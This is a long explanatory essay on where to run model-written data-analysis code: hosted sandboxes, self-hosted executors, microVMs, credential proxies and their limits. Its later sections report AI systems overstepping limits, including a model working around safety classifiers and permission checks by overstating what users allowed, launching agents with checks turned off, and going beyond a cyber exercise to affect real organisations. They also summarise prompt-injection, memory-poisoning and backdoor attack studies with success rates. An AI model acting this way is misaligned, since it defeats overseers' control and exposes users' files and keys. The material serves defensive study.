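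These sums exclude the cost of the model, which is usually larger. In JetBrains' test of machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 5 cost about $5 per task. A local kernel avoids the container charge, but the saving is small when analyzing an ordinary table. Price is a serious argument against hosting only when the work needs a lot of memory for many hours.

### What the limits mean for an analyst

The limits on packages, memory and time are a bigger practical problem. Anthropic's machine has pandas, scikit-learn and other common packages, but can't download more. Google's simple tool doesn't allow additions either, though its list includes geopandas, for maps, and TensorFlow, for neural networks. Neither is on Anthropic's list. If the analyst's forecasting package is missing, the model has to use a different method or the analyst has to run the code elsewhere.

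OpenAI's newer services are more flexible. In its notice *Responses API Container Duration Metrics*, OpenAI says hosted containers can now install libraries over the internet and encourages developers to move from Code Interpreter to its more capable shell tool. In the Agents API, a developer can request an exact version of a package before the agent starts.

Installing packages this way usually means opening the network, which also allows data to leak. Google's agent sandbox lets a developer apply new network rules to an existing machine while keeping its installed packages. The developer should therefore be able to install everything, turn off the network and only then upload the table.

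Variables are easier to lose than files, but Code Interpreter discards both if it is left idle for half an hour, and the model then has to clean the data table again. OpenAI advises developers to treat its containers as temporary and store all their data on their own systems.

Anthropic saves the machine's state after about five idle minutes and can restore it for up to 30 days, so it also keeps uploaded data for that long. The application has to send back the machine's identifier with each request, or Claude gets a new machine. Variables persist between programs only with programmatic tool calling and a recent version of the tool. Otherwise Claude writes each program to a file and runs it as a separate command, so a table loaded by one program isn't in memory for the next. In experiments by May, Nguyen and colleagues, agents that had learned to rely on persistent variables did noticeably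 worse without them.

Hosted sandboxes limit large files in different ways. Google's simple tool returns an error if an uploaded file doesn't fit in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, which rules out most tables with millions of rows. Google's agent sandbox can copy up to 2 GB from the company's cloud storage, but text included directly in a request can't exceed 2 MB in total. On Anthropic's machine, the table and everything the code builds from it have to fit in 5 GiB of memory. OpenAI fixes a container's memory at creation, so an analyst who chose too little has to start again with a larger container.

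Long jobs can exceed a hosted sandbox's time limit. In programmatic tool calling, Anthropic stops a Python cell after 90 seconds and returns a timeout message. The newest version of the tool gives Claude the limit in advance so it can divide the work into shorter cells. Google's simple tool allows only 30 seconds. The model can rewrite code that fails with an error up to five times, but a calculation that needs an hour still won't fit. The agent sandboxes suit longer work better because OpenAI keeps the machine alive between turns and Google keeps it running while a request is in progress. None of the machine sizes the three companies list includes a graphics processor, which the analyst's own workstation may have.

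When an application gives Claude both a hosted sandbox and a shell on the user's computer, Claude sometimes uses the wrong one or acts as if they shared files and variables, according to Anthropic. The company suggests adding instructions that explain the difference. A developer may not realise there are two environments, because Anthropic's current web search and web fetch tools start a sandbox automatically.

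Some organisations can't upload their data. Wu and colleagues say that electricity companies and research laboratories typically have to run models on their own premises because of confidentiality, regulation, reproducibility and cost. The container or virtual machine that Wu and colleagues recommend would have to run there too. OpenAI likewise points customers to a self-hosted sandbox if they need their own computing hardware or a private network.

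## The case for a boundary around compute the user controls

An organisation that can't upload its data can still isolate the code that works on it by building a sandbox on a machine it already controls, such as a laptop or a server in its office or rented cloud account. The data stays where it was, and a cell that goes wrong can reach only the files and network addresses the organisation has allowed.

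Putting a boundary around compute the user controls keeps most of what people like about a local kernel. The analyst chooses the packages, memory and time limits, and no provider discards the machine after twenty idle minutes. But the kernel inside the boundary starts empty, so the model has to load the table and fix its dates again. It only has to do this once if the kernel stays alive.

### A kernel with the network off

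*Isolating Python and Jupyter using firejail* (2025) shows how to isolate Jupyter on one Linux computer. Firejail is a program that runs another program with restricted access to files and the network. The recipe first uses it to create an empty Python environment in the project folder, with the network off. It then turns the network on to install Jupyter and other packages, but hides the rest of the project from the installer. Finally, it starts Jupyter with the network off again.

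No step gives a program both the sales table and an internet connection. The last step also makes the installed packages read-only, because otherwise a cell could hide part of the table among them, and a later installation, which has network access, could send it out.

Turning the network off can block access to Jupyter, because browsers and harnesses normally reach it over a network connection, even on the same computer. The Firejail recipe has Jupyter listen on a Unix socket instead, a channel between programs on one machine. ms-enclave's *Notebook Sandbox (Stateful Kernel)* documents a more common approach, which runs a Jupyter kernel in a Docker container and keeps variables from one call to the next. The harness connects through a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, so ms-enclave forces the container's network on. An analyst who wants to stop the code from sending data out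 has to block that traffic separately.

### Choosing what the sandbox can see

A sandbox on the user's own computer needs access to the user's files. The usual way to provide it is to mount a folder, which makes the folder visible inside the sandbox. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs a whole coding agent in a microVM on the user's computer and offers three ways to handle files.

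If the user shares no folder, the agent works on the microVM's own disk. With a direct mount, the agent reads and writes the real project folder, so if it deletes `sales.csv`, the file is gone from the user's computer. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy of a Git repository (a project folder with a recorded history of changes), and the user collects the agent's changes afterwards.

Docker's ordinary start command mounts the current folder directly, so a user who doesn't choose another mode gets the least protection for the project. Clone mode protects the original files from changes, but Docker warns that the agent can still read everything in the repository folder, including a `.env` file of passwords that the user has told Git to ignore.

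Docker puts the agent and its commands in the same microVM. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes tools that separate them. The agent, which can be Claude Code, Codex or Pi, runs as usual, but every command it issues runs in a Linux sandbox that can access only chosen folders and network hosts. Willison released three prototypes that work the same way from the agent's side. One uses WebAssembly, one uses Apple's container software, and one uses QEMU, a program that simulates a whole computer.

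OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* explains that the harness should be kept apart from model-written commands because it handles logins, billing, approvals and audit logs, which those commands don't need to access. Running both in one place is convenient for a prototype, but a bad command can then interfere with the harness meant to supervise it.

### Pigment's sandbox

Pigment sells business planning software, and its Analyst agent answers questions about customers' data by writing Python. In *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution*, Blondel, Busser and Loisel explain that the company built its own sandbox partly because it didn't want to vet another supplier for price, security and compliance. The engineers also considered hosted sandboxes, including those from model providers, but decided that none gave them enough control.

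The engineers first tried the idea on a test system that held no production data. An existing library, llm-sandbox, started a container for each program and scanned the code for forbidden text patterns. The patterns banned all import statements, and the harness then added the two imports the engineers allowed, pandas and numpy. The model tended to write import statements however they worded the prompt. Each rejected program wasted a container, so they added a quick check for imports before starting the container.

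Blondel and colleagues kept the scan as an early warning but didn't rely on it for security. Code allowed to use pandas may be able to reach system commands through the library's internal modules, much as NVIDIA's red team did with PandasAI.

In production, each program runs in its own pod, a small group of containers in Kubernetes, which is a system that runs containers across many machines. The pod has no network access or credentials, its main file system is read-only, and its temporary files exist only in memory. gVisor separates the code from the host's operating-system kernel. Pigment destroys the pod after the program runs, so the next customer's code can't find anything left behind.

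Starting pods this way was slow at first, because adding a machine to the cluster took more than 30 seconds and downloading the software image to it took another 8 to 12. The engineers solved this by keeping low-priority dummy pods running. When a real program arrives, Kubernetes removes a dummy within milliseconds to make room for it, then builds a new dummy in the background. A sandbox now starts in one to two seconds on average, but Pigment pays for the dummies even when nobody is asking questions.

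The engineers also had to get large tables into a sandbox with no network access. A trusted service outside the sandbox downloads each table from Google's cloud storage and pushes it in, so the sandbox doesn't need internet access or a key to Pigment's storage. Downloading and pushing in a table of 990,000 rows took under a second, although the table had only two columns. With a 1,000-row table, the extra step added about half a second to an analysis that took around 25 seconds.

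This is good evidence that a company with experienced engineers can build such a system in a few weeks and make it fast enough. Blondel and colleagues report no attacks, mishaps or outside tests, so their account doesn't show how well the boundary holds. Pigment also gave up live state, since each pod runs a single program. Its customers ask questions through an agent and may not miss live state, but an analyst exploring a table over an afternoon probably would.

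### The Commit Boundary procedure

Maloyan's PhD thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), describes a procedure called Commit Boundary that combines a code scan, human approval and a container.

The procedure parses each cell the model writes into a syntax tree and rejects the cell if parsing fails. A scanner, typically with 50 to 100 rules, then checks for system calls, network access and file operations and gives the cell a risk score. A cell that scores below a set threshold needs no approval. If the score is above the threshold, a person has to approve the cell, or the procedure blocks it if the system has no human approval step.

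The cell then runs in a new Docker container with limits on time, memory and network access. When the cell finishes, the procedure removes the container, checks the output and writes the code, the result and the risk score to a log. The result goes back to the agent only after these steps.

Maloyan puts the overhead at 0.3 to 0.8 seconds when the container has to start from scratch. Startup takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of that, but would take about 0.05 seconds if a pool of containers were ready. The total is comparable to the time a model takes to write the code, and Maloyan considers it acceptable for interactive use. The total doesn't include the time a person takes to read the cell.

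Ordinary data analysis also reads and writes files, so a low threshold for requiring approval will have the analyst approving harmless cells all day. With a high threshold, nearly all the protection has to come from the container, which is a standard Docker container without the extra layer of isolation that gVisor gives Pigment.

The log also omits any cell that the scanner blocks, a person rejects or the container fails to finish, because the procedure as written exits before the logging step in those cases. Those are the cells an administrator would want to see when looking for signs of an attack.

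Maloyan tested the procedure as part of a package of six defences. The package cut the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios covering planted instructions and compromised tool servers. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now dated. Another defence in the package, a fixed list of the tools an agent may call, could account for much of the improvement, so the result is weak evidence of how much the container contributed.

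### A provider's harness and the user's executor

A company may want the provider to run the agent but the code to run on the company's own machine. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which OpenAI runs the harness and the customer runs an executor, a small program that carries out the harness's commands.

The customer's application first uses its main API key, the secret that identifies it to OpenAI, to create a session. OpenAI returns an identifier for the environment and an address to connect to. The customer then starts the executor, perhaps in a container that holds `sales.csv`, and gives it those two values and a second, restricted key. The executor registers with OpenAI, opens a WebSocket connection and waits.

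When the analyst asks for monthly totals, the model writes a command and the harness sends it over the open connection. The executor runs the command next to the data and returns the printed output. It opens every connection itself, so the company doesn't have to let outside computers connect to its network. The executor needs to reach only two OpenAI addresses, and the company can block everything else the job doesn't require.

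The model's code runs on the same machine as the executor and can read the executor's key. OpenAI acknowledges this and restricts the key to connecting environments to OpenAI, so it can't start sessions, run models or authorise anything else. The main key stays with the application, outside the sandbox. A cell that printed every environment variable would expose the restricted key but not the main key, which is used to pay for the model.

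Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic puts each session in a queue and a program on the customer's machine, called a worker, collects it over an outbound connection. The worker then runs the commands Claude requests and sends back the results. Anthropic also tells customers to keep their main API key off that machine, where Claude's commands could read it.

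Anthropic's restricted key can do more than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, anyone who holds the key can collect work from the environment's queue and submit results to its sessions. If many users share one environment, code running for one of them could use a stolen key to interfere with the others. Anthropic therefore suggests a separate workspace and environment for each group of users that shouldn't trust the others.

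In both designs the provider still receives the commands and their output, but the full table can stay on the customer's machine if the code doesn't print it. Anthropic's version rejects sessions that attach a file through its service, so the customer has to put `sales.csv` on the machine another way.

A self-hosted environment isn't always isolated, and the customer doesn't always own the machine it runs on. OpenAI allows the environment to be a laptop, and if an analyst starts the executor directly on one, the model's commands can access much the same things as they could in a local kernel. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends virtual machines and separate environments for users who must not share data, but the customer has to set them up. OpenAI also offers set-up guides for sandboxes from E2B, Modal and other hosts, and Anthropic lists guides that such hosts publish. Using one of these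 hosts can put the files in another company's cloud.

The technology is also new. OpenAI has customers install an alpha release of the executor, and Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes are in beta.

### Redirecting the code interpreter

LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an application's requests to different companies' models, lets developers who built an application around OpenAI's Code Interpreter run the model's code elsewhere without rewriting the application. LiteLLM's *Swap OpenAI Code Interpreter for E2B/OpenSandbox* objects that OpenAI's container is opaque, that OpenAI bills for it, and that code and often customer data leave the company to reach it.

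The application requests OpenAI's code interpreter as usual. Before the request reaches OpenAI, the LiteLLM gateway replaces that tool with its own. When the model calls the replacement, LiteLLM creates a sandbox, runs the Python code there and adds the output to the conversation. It repeats this until the model gives a final answer, then deletes the sandbox. The application receives the response in OpenAI's usual format.

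The gateway supports two kinds of sandbox, OpenSandbox and E2B. Only OpenSandbox keeps the code inside the company's network, because it runs Docker containers on the company's own servers. E2B is a hosted service, so choosing it mostly replaces one outside company with another. LiteLLM's *Sandbox / Code Execution* states that E2B sandboxes start with internet access and OpenSandbox ones start without it. A developer who switches from OpenSandbox to E2B by editing a few lines of configuration therefore also gives the code internet access by default.

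For data analysis, the biggest limitation is that the feature can't yet upload or download files. LiteLLM promises that uploaded data will stay in the company's sandbox, but for now `sales.csv` has to get there another way. The company could build it into the sandbox's starting image, or the code could fetch it over the network, which requires allowing some outbound traffic.

Each request normally gets a new sandbox. If the application sends a session name, the gateway reuses the sandbox and keeps its variables. It combines the name with a fingerprint of the caller's key, so two customers who both choose "sales" get separate sandboxes. Each key can have ten such sandboxes at a time. Opening an eleventh deletes the one that has been unused the longest, along with any table loaded in it.

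### Two machines in one conversation

Some applications give the model both a hosted sandbox and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The hosted sandbox can handle general calculations, and the local tool can reach the user's private files. Anthropic calls this a "multicomputer environment". Claude sometimes confuses the two machines in this setup.

For example, Claude might load and clean the sales table on the analyst's computer, then send the code for a chart to the hosted sandbox. The cleaned table doesn't exist there, so Python reports an error, which Claude can read and correct. It would be worse if the sandbox still had last month's `sales.csv`, because the code could then run without an error and chart the wrong figures. Claude could also run a command on the analyst's laptop that was meant for the sandbox, and a command that only clears a scratch folder in the sandbox could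 delete real work on the laptop.

Anthropic's remedy is to add a short passage to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model. The passage explains that variables, files and other state don't carry over between machines. It tells Claude to use the hosted sandbox for general computation and the local tools when it needs the user's files. To move a result from one machine to the other, Claude has to include it in the next tool call.

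These instructions may well reduce confusion, but they can't prevent a command from going to the wrong machine. When Claude copies a result into a tool call, the result passes through the conversation and therefore through Anthropic's systems. That works for a dozen monthly totals but not for a confidential table with a million rows. An application that needs only one machine avoids the problem, unless a web search tool has added a second machine.

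Harness developers must also handle the case where Claude calls a local tool and the hosted sandbox together. Anthropic then returns the hosted call without its result, and sends the result only after the application has returned the local tool's output.

### Keeping passwords out of the sandbox

Code in a well-isolated cell may still need a password, for instance to download exchange rates from a paid service. OpenAI and Google can keep such passwords outside their hosted sandboxes, where the model's code can't copy them.

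In OpenAI's version, the developer stores the password in a vault, a separate store for secrets, and lists the hosts that may receive it. The sandbox gets an environment variable containing a meaningless placeholder. The code puts the placeholder in its request, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real password if the request is going to an approved host. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a similar feature, which also ties each key to particular domains.

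OpenAI's vault doesn't supply these passwords to self-hosted sandboxes, so a customer who provides the machine also has to provide the proxy. OpenAI recommends one, and warns that copying a password from a secure store into the sandbox still exposes it to the model's code.

Docker's local sandboxes include such a proxy, which runs on the user's computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* says the real keys normally stay in the operating system's password store. The proxy adds them only to encrypted web requests.

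A web service might also leak the password by repeating it in its reply, for example in an error message that quotes the whole request. For passwords the user has set up individually, Docker's proxy searches the reply for the password, including in several common encodings, and masks it. Docker says this can't catch everything, since a service could split the password across two fields.

Placeholders don't work for every secret. Some services require the program to calculate a signature from the secret, and a signature calculated from a placeholder would be wrong. OpenAI suggests that the application keep the secret and give the model a signing tool.

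Docker handles one common case with an SSH agent, a small program that holds a user's private login keys and signs requests with them. Docker makes it available inside most sandboxes by default. The model's code can't copy a key, but it can request a signature and log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules let it reach.

A proxy can check what a request does as well as where it is going. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* describes one that Anthropic built for the web version of its coding agent. Before attaching the user's GitHub credentials, the proxy checks, for example, that the agent is pushing to the branch the user chose. Such checks limit the damage code can do with an account it is allowed to use, but someone has to write them separately for each service.

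### What the user takes on

The provider manages the machine behind a hosted sandbox. A customer who runs the sandbox has to do that work, which Anthropic says includes securing the software image, restricting the network, storing and replacing keys, choosing which folders to mount, and deciding how long to keep logs. If a worker stops unexpectedly, the customer may also have to delete copies of session data that the worker left behind.

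Anthropic can't inspect the customer's image, so it won't notice if someone has tampered with a package in it. It also can't separate one tool from another inside the sandbox. The customer is also responsible for security updates to the packages in the image and to the software that runs the container or microVM.

The work needed to set up such a boundary varies a lot. An analyst can start one of Willison's prototypes with two commands, and the Firejail recipe is only a few lines long. Pigment needed engineers who understood Kubernetes, and it still has to monitor how many dummy pods to keep running. A small team without that expertise may well get better isolation from a hosted service, if it can upload its data.

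Even a strong microVM protects only what the user leaves out of it. An analyst who mounts an entire home folder to get at one CSV file gives the code every other file in that folder. Anthropic argues, according to InfoQ, that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Compromised code could send out the user's login keys if its network access were not limited, and without file limits it could change files outside the sandbox, escape and regain network access.

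Some gaps in a sandbox are hard to spot. A project folder can contain a hard link, which is a second name for a file that also appears elsewhere on the same disk. Docker warns that with a direct mount, the agent can change that file through the link, because the access rules check only the name inside the project. The agent's code can also run outside the sandbox if the agent edits a script in the mounted folder and the user later runs it.

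Tools can be outside the boundary too. Docker lets an agent in a microVM call MCP servers, the programs that provide its outside tools, and some of these servers run directly on the user's computer. If one of those tools can execute shell commands, the model can act on the user's files without breaking out of the microVM.

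## How often models write and run harmful code

Where code runs matters more because models do not reliably refuse to write harmful code. If they did, an analyst could let a model use the local kernel and worry mainly about accidental mistakes. The models tested in the first benchmarks of code interpreters refused very few harmful requests. Current models resist most known attacks, but an attacker who can keep trying still gets them to write harmful commands.

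### One model in two interpreters

In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) ran 57,000 tests on two open-source code interpreters. They used an older version of Open Interpreter that passed the model's commands straight to the computer's terminal, so the only protection was the model's refusals. The other, OpenCodeInterpreter, scans the code for forbidden operations before running it in a sandbox, and then cleans the output.

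The tests use 25 scenarios from RedCode, a benchmark of risky code that Guo and colleagues published in 2024. Six scenarios concern files, five concern cybersecurity and four concern the operating system. The rest cover areas such as data processing and biased code. Some scenarios are plainly destructive, but others look like normal work. One case is a request for a script that prints the path of every file in the `/app/` folder. CIBER classifies this as an attack on sensitive files, although an analyst might want the same script for routine work.

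Each scenario has 30 cases, and Ba and colleagues tried every case with four kinds of attack, for 3,000 tests. They repeated these with six models and three ways of wording the harmful request, making 54,000 tests. In the last 3,000 tests, they ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on OpenCodeInterpreter as well as Open Interpreter. It is the only model they tried on both.

A model can write that it won't do something and then run the code anyway, so CIBER checked the machine for changes after each test. A program compared files with their earlier checksums, compared settings with a backup and looked at the list of running processes. CIBER counted the attack as a success if something had changed, and as an attempt if the model agreed to the request but nothing changed. The program repaired any damage before the next test.

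Checking the machine is better than judging a model by what it says, but it suits some scenarios more than others. Printing a password file changes nothing on disk, so under the stated rule it should count as an attempt, not a success. Ba and colleagues nevertheless report high success rates for reading sensitive files.

These are the attack success rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo with requests in plain language:

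| Attack | What the attacker controls | Open Interpreter | OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | A false chat history in which the model ran harmful code and the user praised it | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Indirect injection | The code about to run, or the output the model reads | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Direct injection | The user's message, which presents the harmful request as an order or a debugging job | 67.5% | 62.0% |
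| Backdoor | The system prompt, which contains a rule that a trigger word sets off | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Overall | | 63.2% | 60.0% |

The sandbox and code checks lowered the overall rate by only about three percentage points, and they helped most against memory poisoning. Ba and colleagues suggest that OpenCodeInterpreter makes the model less likely to copy what it supposedly did earlier, and that its checks stop harmful code after the model has written it. The two interpreters differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

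The backdoor attack succeeded more often overall on OpenCodeInterpreter than on Open Interpreter because the trigger worked in 65.9% of tests, compared with 45.3%. Once the trigger had worked, the attack succeeded slightly less often on OpenCodeInterpreter, 57.7% of the time compared with 62.9%.

The indirect injection figures aren't directly comparable. On OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers swapped the model's code for hostile code just before it ran, so the model had no chance to refuse. The 72.4% therefore shows how much hostile code got past the checks and the sandbox. On Open Interpreter, they put hostile text into the output of an earlier step, and the model had to read it and write the harmful code itself. The 69.6% mostly shows how often the text got GPT-3.5 Turbo to do so. Checks that let through nearly three-quarters of the hostile code are weak protection, which fits what NVIDIA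 found when it attacked PandasAI.

Both interpreters ran inside Docker containers to keep the attacks from harming outside systems. CIBER therefore compares a container that has an extra sandbox and code checks with a container that doesn't. It doesn't test code running directly on somebody's laptop, where a deleted file could be the only copy. Every test included an attack, so the 63.2% doesn't measure how often an ordinary request, such as one for a sales chart, ends in damage.

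### Which model, and which kind of harm

In CIBER, changing the model made more difference than changing the interpreter. On Open Interpreter, with no code checks, attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded 48.0% of the time, the lowest rate of any combination in the study. GPT-5-mini refused 22.5% of the requests, compared with 1.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But more capable models weren't always safer, as GPT-4o wrote better code than GPT-3.5 Turbo and had a higher attack success rate, at 69.3%. Ba and colleagues think this was because GPT-4o followed instructions more faithfully, including the attacker's.

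Attacks also succeeded more often when the request described the code instead of including it. The success rate was 48.4% for requests with finished code, 55.6% for plain-language requests and 62.5% for requests that described the code step by step in words. The researchers suspect that a model tends to copy finished code exactly, which a scanner can easily recognise. When given a description, the model writes its own version, which may not contain any of the patterns on the scanner's list.

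The agents often refused openly destructive commands to the operating system. They were much worse at refusing when recognizing the harm required context, as with reading a private file, or technical knowledge, as with weak encryption. For someone choosing where to run code, the private files matter more, because a laptop has many more of them than a new hosted sandbox.

### Heavy workloads on hosted machines

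An earlier benchmark, *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025), tested the hosted interpreters themselves with 1,260 prompts that ask for code likely to use up processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty prompts make the request directly. The other 1,200 combine 60 tasks with 20 cover stories, such as a team that needs a heavy load to adjust its servers. One task is to create a million pandas Series (single columns of data) and report how much memory they use.

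The seven models, all from OpenAI or Google, rarely refused. GPT-4.1 refused 0.5% of the prompts. o4-mini refused the most, at 7.1%, but also completed the most tasks, at 70.2%. The refusal rates slightly understate the models' caution, because GPT-4.1 Mini answered 37.1% of the prompts with a question and some models suggested a lighter task.

Many of the remaining runs hit a time limit, including 65.1% of those with Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. That number is hard to interpret because Chua's paper gives the benchmark's limit as five minutes in one place and three minutes in another, and Google's tool stopped code after 30 seconds. A timeout may also show that the provider's limit worked.

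It isn't clear that completing one of these tasks does any harm. Chua kept the prompts within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, about 1 to 2 GB of memory and no network. In one example, the model built a 1.9 GB array, reported its size and stopped. The provider lost a little computing time, and a refusal would have annoyed a user who really wanted to test a server.

Chua didn't test a local kernel, where the result might be different. A million objects could fill the laptop's memory and crash the kernel, erasing everything the analyst had loaded. A memory limit would prevent most of that damage whether or not the model refuses.

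### What current models refuse

Nearly all the models in these two benchmarks are several generations old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the tools of its coding agent, Claude Code, and tested it on 61 requests that break the company's rules, such as requests for malware or spying software. It ran each request ten times, with no safeguards beyond the model's training and the agent's normal instructions. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. It also helped with 98.4% of a separate set of legitimate requests that sounded suspicious.

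That is far from the 1.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in CIBER, but the two tests used different requests, and malware is easier to recognise than a script that reads the wrong file. About one in ten malicious requests still got some help, which matters to a company that runs code for the public. For an analyst working alone, instructions hidden in the data are a bigger risk.

### Planted instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents with planted text. In coding scenarios, 2.51% of participants' chats with the agents ended in a successful attack. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its visible reply met certain conditions, such as hiding the attack from the user, so the rate leaves out some harmful actions. The paper also suggests that the coding conversations may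 have resembled the models' safety training, which could make the rate lower than it would be elsewhere.

The security company Gray Swan, which organised the competition, turned attacks of this kind into a benchmark of how well models resist planted instructions. Anthropic published results in September for 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models. Success rates varied widely between models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, or 0.3% in coding scenarios. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts across all scenarios, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

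The rate also depends on the date of the test. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September the rate was 4.8%, but Anthropic's report had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then.

Tests of complete coding agents have found higher rates. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted instructions in a project's files and gave the agent a routine job. When the job was to run the project's tests, the attack succeeded in 45.0% of runs against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and in 12.5% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Codex with GPT-5.5 raised an alert in 2.5% of runs.

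The same study has a comparison closer to CIBER's, with GPT-5.4 running in two coding agents. The attack succeeded in 51.3% of runs in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode, which is open source. So the harness can make a large difference, even if OpenCodeInterpreter's checks made only a small one. The user's phrasing also mattered. When the job was to set up the project's software, attacks on Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded 17.5% of the time after a terse request and 37.5% after a vague one full of typos. Each of these figures appears to be based on about 40 runs, so small differences between them don't mean much.

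*CARI* (2026) also tested the same models in different harnesses. Attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 84.7% of the time in a minimal harness and 61.3% in Codex. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 98.0% of the time in the minimal harness and 58.7% in Claude Code. In both Codex and Claude Code, attempts to collect the computer's network address or clear the agent's history always worked, but attempts to add an attacker's login key never did. Attempts to collect local account information worked 13.3% of the time in Codex and never in Claude Code. The attacks that failed most often in the two products had originally used openly suspicious commands or file names, so the products may have reacted to the wording rather than the action.

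*IterInject* (2026) found that attackers could get Claude Code to leak information more easily than to make lasting changes. It tested attacks on nine targets, refining each attack based on how the agent responded. The attacks fully succeeded on all three targets that involved leaking information, such as reading a sensitive file or revealing environment variables. They succeeded on two of the three that involved running something temporary, such as a shell command. They made some progress on all three that involved creating or changing files, but did not fully succeed on any. A disguised attack written without refinement succeeded on only one of the nine targets.

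Nine targets are too few for a precise rate, but the result fits Ba and colleagues' finding that agents block overt deletion more reliably than the theft of private files. The results in *CARI* don't show the same pattern. Where the pattern holds, it is a particular problem for local kernels, because code that prints the keys in an analyst's environment variables doesn't look destructive.

All of these researchers wrote or chose their attacks to work. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* instead used 43 attacks that people had left on GitHub, replaying each one once against five models with simulated tools. All 43 failed against four of the models. Two of those four, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, often pointed out the attack while finishing the legitimate task.

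About one in five attacks succeeded against the fifth model, which was small and fast. In one case it contacted the attacker's web address and printed the environment variables. Small models are cheap enough to run on every incoming message, as the researchers point out, so the agents that process the most untrusted text may well use the models most vulnerable to attack.

### When the attacker can keep trying

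VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had failed in all 200 attempts, with no extra safeguards. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully."

Gray Swan then improved its attack tool, Shade, by training it for longer and on a wider range of attacks. Shade refines attacks automatically on 40 coding scenarios and makes 200 attempts at each. Anthropic published results for both versions in September, with and without its probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering.

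| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% because the attacker got better, so a low rate against one attacker is evidently a poor predictor of the rate against another. The probes helped a lot, but even with them the stronger attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

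The chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, but it also depends on how the successes are distributed. The earlier attacker against Fable 5.1 with probes succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and, with 200 attempts per scenario, broke 18 of the 40 scenarios (45%). If each attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of working, the chance of breaking a given scenario would be 1 − (1 − 0.0205)²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The successes must therefore cluster in certain scenarios, and an attacker who finds a weak one can expect to succeed there repeatedly.

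The Fable 5.1 figures partly describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Anthropic's classifiers flag as possible hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among these, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But Fable 5.1 may have faced easier attacks, because the classifiers had already diverted the most suspicious requests.

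Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive" test. The attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. The coding tests also left out the second classifier in Claude Code's default mode, which blocks dangerous actions after the model has chosen them. For an analyst who opens a stranger's CSV file, the risk is higher than February's zero but probably lower than 12.80%.

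These figures are also one release old, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A new model may well do better, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Harm with no attacker

A model can also do harm when nobody has tried to make it. Accidental deletions are the familiar example, but a model may also get around a restriction to finish its task. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, the model launched other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases together made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete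 the user's task and had no separate aim.

That figure is the closest these sources come to a rate for everyday work. It is far below the rates in the attack tests, but it covers only one company's staff and the behaviour that the monitoring caught.

The rate can be much higher in unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and asked it to break into something, so the result doesn't predict what happens with ordinary requests, such as making a sales chart. The institute had also deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard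 practice in such tests until it later changed the policy.

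## Whether a watching user can stop a harmful cell

In a local kernel with no isolation, a harmful cell does its damage unless somebody stops it. The analyst can refuse to run the cell, interrupt the kernel while the cell is running, read the cell afterwards, or try to undo its effects.

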